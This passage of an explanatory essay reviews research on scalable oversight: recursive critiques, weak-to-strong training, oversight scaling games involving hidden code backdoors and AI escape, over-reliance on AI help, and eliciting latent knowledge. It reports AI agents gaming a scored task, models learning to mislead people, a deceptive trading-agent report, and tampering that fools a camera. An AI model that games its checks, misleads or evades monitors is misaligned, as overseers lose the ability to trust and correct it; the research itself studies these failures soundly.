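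The most encouraging result is that a version whose reinforcement learning used only the opening of each book summarised whole books about as well as a version trained on every part of the tree. The opening consisted of the first 10 to 13 passages and a single summary combining them. The comparison makes the smaller training set look somewhat better than it should, because training on the full tree went badly and the last model it produced was worse than the one before.

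The final summary can leave out important information however carefully people check each step. If a character's resentment shows in only one sentence of each passage, every 100-word summary can reasonably omit it, and the final summary will then miss the book's main theme. All 133 summaries would pass, because the checkers compared each one only with the text the model was given. Wu and colleagues mention mystery novels, where a detail turns out to matter only much later. They also found that the model misread a scene in *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The passage alone doesn't make this clear, and the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage.

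Research plans can have the same kind of flaw. A plan might assume on page 3 that 200 patients will finish a trial and say on page 40 that half of them usually drop out. Both pages may look fine to whoever checks them.

Summaries of whole books got significantly lower ratings than summaries from any of the individual steps, partly because errors built up from one step to the next. The researchers know this only because people read whole books, 80 readings in all. With work that no person can judge, nobody could make that comparison, and developers would see only the higher ratings for the steps.

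### Judging a critique instead of the work

A person who can't follow a long proof may still be able to judge a review of it, because the review shows which steps matter. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still. In their procedure, one person reads two answers to a question and writes a critique that ends with their own answer. The next person reads two of these critiques, along with the original answers, and writes a critique of the critiques that also ends with an answer.

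The first test of this used only people. Thirty-two graduates worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese examinations. In mathematics, people answering alone were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for those who read two answers and 91 per cent for those who read two critiques.

However, an answer based on two critiques draws on five pieces of work, and a vote among five people would also be more accurate than one person's answer. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each stage with a majority vote of about the same effort. In mathematics, a vote among five separate answers was 82 per cent accurate, so critiques clearly improved accuracy. A vote among first-level critiques was 87 per cent accurate. Across the five subjects, people who judged critiques beat a vote among first-level critiques by between 0 and 4 percentage points, or fewer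 than three questions out of 64. They were also faster than the first-level critics in four of the five subjects. Judging critiques may well be easier, but the gain in accuracy is small.

The researchers then used harder mathematics and English questions, on which two AI models did better than the participants. This is closer to the real problem because people were judging work they could not have done as well themselves.

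| Percentage of correct answers | Maths, smaller model | Maths, larger model | English, smaller model | English, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 44 | 44 | 34 | 34 |
| AI alone | 46 | 63 | 52 | 66 |
| People who read AI answers | 53 | 69 | 59 | 67 |
| People who read AI critiques | 56 | 70 | 67 | 64 |
| People who read AI critiques of critiques | 55 | 66 | 64 | 72 |

People who read two of the model's answers did better than either people or the model alone, and this step accounted for most of the improvement. Critiques helped in three of the four cases, but adding another level of critique made people less accurate in three of the four. This gives little support to the idea that each further level is easier to judge.

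The choice of questions also helped. The researchers removed any question the model always got wrong, because identical answers would have left nothing to compare, but those questions matter most when people rely on an AI's account of its own work.

When AI models did all the judging, critiques mostly failed to improve on the first answers. In a test on questions that one model found difficult, the model was right 98 per cent of the time when both answers it read were correct and 56 per cent when one was. When both were wrong, it could rarely reject them and find a better answer, and was right only 1 per cent of the time. People can at least bring outside knowledge to a critique, and the next section covers how much AI critics help them.

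### Learning from a weaker teacher

The methods so far try to improve the judgements that people give. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took flawed judgements as given and measured how much a capable model could learn from them. Since no superhuman system was available to test, these OpenAI researchers used a small model in place of people and a large one in place of the superhuman system. For each task, they did the following:

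1. They trained the weak model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, with some mistakes.
2. They trained the strong model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, the measure that Ye and Benton also used, with the weak model as the baseline:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

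A strong model that merely copied its teacher, mistakes included, would recover nothing.

Burns and colleagues had a reason to expect the model to do more than copy its weak labels, mistakes included. A model that can write complicated code probably already has some internal representation of whether code does what the user wanted. The weak labels only have to indicate that this is the distinction to use, and they may do so well enough even if some of them are wrong.

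The strong models nearly always did better than their teachers, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size and almost nothing when the teacher was very small. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, the models usually recovered about 10 per cent and rarely more than 20.

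The third task matters most here because it involves training a reward model, which is a summary of human feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman systems without better methods. They could not explain why the results were so much worse for reward models than for the language tasks.

#### Getting more out of weak labels

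On the language tasks, results were much better when the training also rewarded the strong student for being confident in its own predictions, even when the weak teacher's labels disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. It also made the student copy fewer of the teacher's mistakes. But the method would strengthen any errors the student was confident about, and it did worse than ordinary training when the two models were close in ability.

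Burns and colleagues also tried training models in steps, using a small model's labels to train a slightly larger one, whose labels then trained a larger one still. This helped considerably in chess, where weak labels worked much better when the two models were close in size. It helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all with reward models.

Extra practice at predicting the text of the answers, without any information about which ones people preferred, raised the reward models' recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping the training at the best moment as well would have brought recovery to between 30 and 40 per cent, but the researchers could find that moment only by looking at the correct answers, which they call cheating.

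A strong student can get worse if it trains for too long on a weak teacher's labels. When the gap between them was large, the student often improved at first, then got worse before it had been through the training examples once, as it picked up the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the quality of the weak model and on what the training rewards, and it advises against training for too long on weak labels.

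#### Small models in place of people

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. One is that large models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, not from the output of small models, so a future system may imitate human mistakes much more easily than the large models in their experiments imitated a small model's mistakes. It could then learn what people would say instead of what is true, a danger that a later section covers.

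The strong models had also been trained on plenty of text in which people do these tasks well. No such text exists for judging science beyond human understanding, so that ability may be harder to draw out. An experiment on images partly addressed this concern. A newer model, trained until then without labelled pictures, learned from an old image classifier's labels and still did much better than the classifier.

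Unlike people overseeing work that no one can judge, the researchers had correct answers for every task, which they needed to calculate the gap. They also tested only the reward models' accuracy and did not train another system on the scores, so the results don't show how soon over-optimisation would begin.

### Having AI search for better methods

Anthropic has since used this set-up to test whether AI can do research on the problem. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods. The weak teacher had about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the strong student about four billion. The researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap on a set of chat tasks.

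Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five more days. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results on a forum, and they could send each method to a server that returned its score. After a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, their best method recovered 97 per cent.

This method also did well on tasks the agents had not worked on, recovering 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding, where the researchers' method recovered half as much. The agents' second-best method recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the infrastructure it uses to train its products, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks the trial may have been too simple, since it tested one idea with a basic scoring method. It also says the agents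 tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

Some of the agents tried to game the task. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. An agent that was meant to predict whether code was correct instead ran the code against tests and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified both. Both tricks would have scored well without being any use for supervising a stronger model.

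The server scored the agents' attempts against correct answers it held, and the agents could try one idea after another until something worked. The 97 per cent therefore shows how much a search can achieve when every attempt is scored reliably. Developers supervising a system beyond human understanding would have no such scores. Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and suggests that the main difficulty in this kind of research could become judging results rather than having ideas.

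In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. Public tests already measure these failures, so the follow-up is further evidence that AI can improve a measurable score, but it doesn't address work that nobody can measure.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

None of these experiments says much about how quickly oversight gets worse as the system being overseen becomes more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by treating oversight as a contest. One AI model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. Each model gets an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have, for each role. If the overseer's score is *E*<sub>G</sub> and its opponent's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer's chance of winning is

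$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. An opponent 400 points ahead cuts the overseer's chance to 9 per cent.

The researchers had models play four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful change in a program and another inspects the program.
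- In Wargames, an AI in a fictional company tries to escape while another AI monitors it.

They then compared each model's score in the games with its general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors. Stronger attackers mainly produced more working backdoors, which were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers. How fast oversight weakens therefore depends a good deal on the task.

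Engels and colleagues used these results to calculate how likely a chain of overseers is to succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

Dividing oversight into more steps, with each system overseeing a more capable one, can help or hurt. Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill in either role. In a game that favours neither side, a single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24 per cent of the time, but both succeed only 6 per cent of the time. If the game instead gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, the whole chain succeeds 50 per cent of the time with one step,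 58 per cent with two and 56 per cent with three. Adding steps works best when each overseer already has the advantage over the next system.

For their own games, Engels and colleagues calculated the best possible chain across a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

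Debate's figure is much higher than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The figures fall further as the gap widens, and Debate's levels off at about 50 per cent.

These numbers are more useful as a warning than as a forecast. The models played only single steps, and the results for chains assume that the fitted trends continue and that failures at one step don't affect the next. The attackers were ordinary models told to misbehave, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. None of the four games involved a reward model or any other summary of human feedback, so Engels and colleagues suggest applying their method to training on human feedback next. No people took part either, although the first overseer in a real chain would be a person, and nobody has measured people's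 skill in these roles on the same scale.

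## Does AI assistance make people better judges?

AI assistance can make people more accurate on average but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI judges 80 out of 100 research plans correctly. An expert working alone judges 70 correctly, including eight of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. If the expert reads the AI's verdict first and always accepts it, the expert's accuracy rises to 80 per cent, but the expert now gets those eight plans wrong. A reward model or rubric based on the expert's verdicts would reproduce the AI's mistakes as if they were human opinions.

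To find out whether AI assistance is worth giving, developers need to know how often people are right when the AI is wrong, as well as how often they are right overall. If people only repeat the AI's opinion, developers could use that opinion without paying an expert.

### Sandwiching

To test whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, researchers need a task that somebody can still mark. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. Ye and Benton's experiments used a version of this design with a stronger AI model as the expert.

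In a simplified test in 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant, and used an answer key in place of the experts. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words, and the limit of five minutes per question was too short to read the story.

| Correct answers | Exam questions | Questions on stories |
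|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but this result comes from only four people per task. The researchers had dropped one person from each group of five because that person did better alone than the model did, and so had nothing to learn from it. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of using the model worked, but nobody could give them correct answers for work beyond human understanding.

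People's confidence rose even more than their accuracy. On exam questions, confidence went from 54 to 80 per cent. When the four participants' combined vote was 99 per cent confident, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81 per cent of the time. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they didn't know enough to check them. They could check claims about the stories, and one participant's most reliable strategy was to ask the model for a quotation from the text that contained the answer.

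Other researchers have had models write critiques for people to read. Bowman and colleagues (2022) saw their results as support for work by Saunders and colleagues (2022), which suggested that language models could help people with difficult tasks. In 2024 OpenAI researchers introduced CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in AI-written code. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it could not do better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off between making its critiques thorough and avoiding invented bugs. If a more thorough critic invents more bugs, the reader has to work out which ones are real.

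### Why people did better than the model

The people in Bowman and colleagues' experiment may have succeeded without evaluating the model's arguments. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on exam questions, people were significantly less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model. They suggest that participants answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy would beat both people alone and the model alone, but it would stop working once the model knew everything the people knew.

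The reanalysis doesn't prove this, since harder questions may lead to longer conversations. It also doesn't explain the results on the stories, where participants had no prior knowledge.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer from memory. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They answered correctly 55 per cent of the time before talking to the model and 71 per cent afterwards. If they had accepted the model's answer every time, they would have scored 75 per cent.

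Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. The researchers hoped this would counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. These participants scored 73 per cent and the others 69, but the planned test found no significant overall benefit. Those who read the arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong, a promising result that the researchers had not planned to test for.

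In 72 cases, a participant was right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues point out that this would not work on a model that is wrong in a consistent way, or one that deceives people competently.

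Their second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then had about 20 minutes to research it online. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Experts thought that whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one point on its list was likely to help people discover the error.

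The list didn't make people more accurate. Those who had it were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those who didn't. GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time. If everyone used the full 20 minutes, the group did about 1,700 hours of research and was no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. The research also made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

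These results fit a wider pattern. A review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Even when an AI is better than people overall, people may be better on some cases. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such cases in fact-checking. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given real users, and asked trained fact-checkers to decide whether each sentence was accurate.

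They also built an AI rater to check the same sentences. It splits each sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times per sentence, and a program removes badly formatted attempts. The most common verdict among the rest becomes the AI's final verdict, and the share of those attempts that agree with it is the AI's confidence.

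The AI rater was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences. People recruited online, who could also search the web, were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote. But the majority vote was more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. It was right about 71.3 per cent of them, and the AI was right about 60.5 per cent.

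Jain and colleagues therefore used the people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest, a method they call hybridisation. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent. The improvement is small because an 11-point gain on 15 per cent of the sentences adds only 1.6 points to overall accuracy. The gain may be smaller on new material, because the researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured it.

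The three experts in the opening case could use this method to choose which ten plans to read each day, but they would never see the plans that the AI judge was confidently wrong about. The published percentages imply that the fact-checking AI made about 236 mistakes, and that about 125 of them, more than half, were on sentences above the cut-off, which no person would have seen.

### What to show the person

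The AI rater is less accurate on the uncertain sentences than the people who check them, but its work can also help those people. To find out how much of that work to show them, Jain and colleagues ran ten versions of the task, each with a different group of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the others saw various combinations of the AI's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The table compares three of the groups on the 280 uncertain sentences.

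| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other figures) | 70% |

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right, but made them much worse judges than unaided people when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, or trusting an AI when one would have done better without it. It happened despite repeated on-screen warnings that the information could be misleading. Adding the AI's confidence did not prevent it, and people also over-relied when they saw only a verdict and a confidence score. In a further test, an offer to double people's hourly pay if they were at least 80 per cent accurate did not reduce over-reliance either.

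Quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that a quotation may still be useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference. A short debate, in which people saw one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not, also made no clear difference. The debate didn't cause over-reliance, but people may have ignored it, since it was twice as long as any other form of help. The AI also had no training in arguing for both sides.

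Of the nine kinds of help, only quotations significantly improved overall accuracy on these sentences. With nine comparisons, one significant result could be partly luck, so the finding needs to be replicated.

#### The effect of practice

When Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw quotations and combined these ratings with the AI's confident verdicts, accuracy reached 91.3 per cent, two points higher than with ratings from the unaided people in the first round. However, many of the people in the new round could have practised in earlier ones, so some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the quotations.

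A third round suggests that practice helped a great deal. Without help, people judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. Combining their majority vote with the AI's confident verdicts gave almost the same accuracy whether people had no help (90.3 per cent) or saw quotations (90.5 per cent). Showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74 to 70 per cent.

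AI assistance that helps beginners may therefore do nothing for experienced judges, or even make their judgements worse. The experts who read research plans are probably more like the people in the third round.

### Fewer corrections in other tasks

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested people on a wider range of tasks than fact-checking single sentences. The project, which Rishub Jain also led, used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, many of them close to the real work of supervising AI. For example, participants decided whether a message from an AI was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The researchers compared judgements from 416 people with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

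Without AI help, the most common answer among three people was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for Sonnet. But on 12.7 per cent of all questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Gemini was more accurate than the people on the test questions, but the people corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. The two AI models tended to make the same mistakes, so a person can add information that a second, more accurate AI would not.

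The researchers tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet proposed up to three answers with a reason for each, in random order and without showing its confidence. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest for the person.

| Help | Right overall | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
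| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Gemini's help made people slightly more accurate overall, while removing about two-fifths of their corrections. To see what this costs, suppose developers had a perfect way of choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. They would be right whenever at least one of the two was right:

$$P(\text{either right}) = P(\text{AI right}) + P(\text{AI wrong}) \times P(\text{person right} \mid \text{AI wrong})$$

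Gemini was right 63.4 per cent of the time. Unaided people were right in 36.2 per cent of the cases Gemini got wrong, so a perfect method of combining their judgements with Gemini's would be right 76.6 per cent of the time (63.4 + 36.6 × 0.362). People who had Gemini's help were right in only 21.8 per cent of the cases it got wrong, so the same method would be right 71.4 per cent of the time (63.4 + 36.6 × 0.218). Gemini's help raised people's own accuracy by two points but lowered the best possible combined accuracy by about five.

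In one example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips. In its report to its manager, it disclosed the tips and said it had considered them but not acted on them directly. The dataset labels this report as not deceptive because it reveals what the agent knew. Three unaided people agreed. Another three saw Sonnet's reasons for and against calling the report deceptive, and all of them called it deceptive. They were less confident than the unaided group, so they seem to have deferred to the AI despite their doubts.

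Offering alternatives rarely prevented this kind of error. On the deception questions, when Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but also listed the right one, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they may have been responding to how persuasive its reasons were.

Breaking a question into smaller ones could also steer people towards an answer. In another dataset, people had to predict which of two replies a chatbot user had preferred. The user had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and one reply ended by asking about a film the user had watched. Gemini's smaller questions were whether the user had mentioned a film and whether this reply included an irrelevant reference. Gemini had already answered "no" and "yes" and named the other reply as better. All three people with this help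 agreed with it, while three people without it chose the reply that mentioned the film, as the user had. The smaller questions drew attention to the detail that people most needed the earlier conversation to judge. The researchers caution that this conversation was missing, so the reference to the film may have made sense to the user.

The change was particularly worrying in tasks for the household robot. When the instructions described an unsafe task in detail, unaided people correctly refused it 89.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's.

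#### Why choosing between people and AI didn't help

Shi and colleagues also tested many rules for choosing between the people's answers and the AI's, across 260 combinations of data, models and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

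The main difficulty was that the models' confidence was not a good enough guide to when they were wrong. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for Gemini and 50 per cent by chance. On unsafe tasks for the robot, people could have corrected Sonnet in 39 cases, but a rule based on consistency kept Sonnet's answer because it had given the same wrong answer all five times. Jain and colleagues had more success with a rater trained for a single task, whose confidence came from 50 attempts.

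The results about assistance are less certain than the large number of judgements suggests. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. On two datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people. This may partly explain why Sonnet's help reduced accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26 percentage points. The researchers did not test showing people quotations without a verdict, the form of help that did best in the earlier study.

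### Keeping human judgement independent

An expert's approval is evidence that a plan is good only if the expert would probably have rejected a bad one. If experts approve whatever the AI approves, their agreement is not evidence that the AI is right, however many of them agree.

Of the kinds of help in these studies, quotations without a verdict have the best evidence of preserving people's ability to disagree. The AI finds the evidence, and the person decides what it means. For a research plan, an AI could put the assumption that 200 patients will finish the trial next to a statement from 37 pages later that half of patients usually drop out. This would save experts reading time and leave the judgement to them, but none of these studies tested it on research plans.

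An AI can still influence people through the evidence it selects. It might show an expert every passage that supports a plan and leave out the one that undermines it. Jain and colleagues reduced this risk by giving people links to the sources and the full search results, and by checking that the quotations were genuine. People took longer to judge each sentence when they had quotations, perhaps because they were following the links.

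The risk is greater if the AI is rewarded for approval. Recchia and colleagues describe 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues in which an AI argued for a single answer that was not always correct. Stronger models won more agreement from the judges, and the judges became less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another 2024 paper, claims that ordinary training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead people. It would therefore be unwise to let the trained system choose the evidence experts use to judge its work.

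Developers can also ask for the expert's opinion before showing any help. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people and AI did worse together when the AI gave its answer first. Some of their participants found that asking the model for facts before asking for an answer kept them from being primed to believe something false. Shi and colleagues likewise recommend testing help that comes only after people give their own judgement.

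Committing to an answer first doesn't prevent people from deferring to the model later. In both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people estimated how likely each answer was before they saw anything from the model, and many still followed it when it was wrong. But developers can compare these first estimates with the final judgements and the correct answer to find out whether the model's help informs people or merely persuades them. In the first experiment, people moved about twice as far (in log-odds) towards the model's answer when it was right as when it was wrong. The conversations therefore gave them some useful information, though not enough to match the model's accuracy.

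First judgements may be poor when the work is difficult, and experts who have to judge the work unaided first will read fewer plans. The three experts could do two or three of their ten daily readings without AI help and use it for the rest. If they caught noticeably fewer flaws with AI help than without it, the developers would know to change the AI's help before using those judgements to train anything.

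## Could a faithful summary of human judgement still mislead?

A feedback summary that predicts the experts' verdicts perfectly will give a dangerous plan a high score whenever the experts would approve it. Suppose the three experts judge without AI help, never get tired and always agree, and a reward model learns to predict their verdicts without error. One of the thousand plans has a dangerous flaw in a part that relies on science nobody understands. The experts would see nothing wrong, so the reward model gives the plan a high score.

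The developers wanted a high score to mean that a plan is sound, but it means that the experts would call the plan sound. These differ only when the experts misjudge a plan. Checking the scores against the experts' verdicts can't reveal those mistakes, so the developers need some other way to find out whether a plan is sound.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) work through this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* using an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI controls the building's machinery, which is too complicated for people to operate. One model within the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate examples of predicted footage, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted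 footage the second model rates highest.

People can rate the predicted footage without understanding the actions that would produce it. But one sequence of actions might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond on the pedestal after a thief has taken the real one. People would rate this footage highly because it looks perfect. Such sequences may be extremely rare, but the AI searches for highly rated sequences, so it will choose one of these if every sequence that doesn't tamper with the camera looks slightly worse.

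The predictor could hardly have predicted this footage without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a part that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. With an honest reporter, people could reject the plan without knowing how the theft worked. Cotra explains in the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, a post about this work, that the thief's method may be beyond human understanding as long as people can understand the outcome. The same is true of some flaws in research plans. For example, anyone can understand that a trial would harm patients, even if nobody can follow the reason. But a mistaken step in incomprehensible mathematics may have no description that people could understand.

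#### Two reporters with the same training score

To train the reporter, developers need questions with known answers. People can supply the answers in easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The developers then hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in hard cases.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on the easy cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, this reporter finds the diamond in that record and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

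| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond plainly safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Theft with clumsy tampering | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Theft that a person overlooks | Stolen | Safe | Safe |
| Theft with undetectable tampering | Stolen | Safe | None |

Training adjusts the reporter to match the answers in the last column. Both reporters match them in the first two cases, so these cases favour neither. In the third case, only the human simulator matches the person's mistaken answer, so training favours it. Suppose people mislabel 2 per cent of the examples, always because the footage is misleading. A reporter that gives the true answer with 98 per cent confidence will have an average penalty of about 0.1, on the same logarithmic measure used for reward models. A reporter that has learned where people go wrong can get close to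 0. If the mistakes were random, neither reporter could predict them, so they would favour neither.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the argument to a chatbot that has learned to say whatever its questioner is most likely to believe. When the questioner asks for an important superintelligent insight, the chatbot blames all problems on people the questioner already dislikes, which delights the questioner.

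An ordinary reward model is in a worse position than the reporter because it is explicitly designed to simulate human judgement. The reporter also has access to the predictor's internal information, while a reward model receives only the finished output and may have much less information than the system that wrote it.

#### How strong the argument is

The argument proves that honest answers on easy cases don't guarantee honest answers on hard ones, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. The weak-to-strong experiments are also somewhat encouraging, since students trained on flawed labels often did better than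 their teachers.

Christiano and colleagues reject the method anyway because they want one that works in the worst case. In their procedure, a "builder" proposes a way of training and a "breaker" looks for a plausible situation in which it would fail. Here, the breaker imagines that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how facts depend on one another, with probabilities attached. Real AI systems are messier, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a method that fails in this simple situation is unlikely to work in a messier one. This caution is reasonable for a system whose failure would be catastrophic. Developers who could tolerate occasional failures, and would find out about them, might accept much weaker assurance.

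The obvious precaution is to install more cameras, including some that monitor the others. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because the AI would still be searching for plans that fool all of them at once. Developers could also refuse to build systems that choose plans people can't follow, but someone else might build them if they turned out to be very effective.

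*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for better proposals, describes a proposal that uses pairs of imagined worlds. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show identical footage. The human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward by responding to any difference between the worlds, such as a change in the camera's software, even if its answers about the diamond were wrong.

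In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress or at least understand clearly why the problem was hard. In a series of lectures in 2026, Christiano argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that nobody could yet rely on any of the available fixes (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The Alignment Research Center, which he leads, is working on a theoretical backup plan.

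### Working out what the expert believed

A mistaken verdict can still be good evidence of what a person wants if developers know what the person thought they were seeing. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it seemed to be holding the ball, and people approved. Ordinary training then rewards putting the hand there. If the developers knew that the person believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could count the approval in favour of grasping instead.

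Lang and Forré put this into mathematics by assuming that people value features of what an AI does. The true worth of the AI's behaviour, and the score a person gives after observing it, are

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega \qquad\qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

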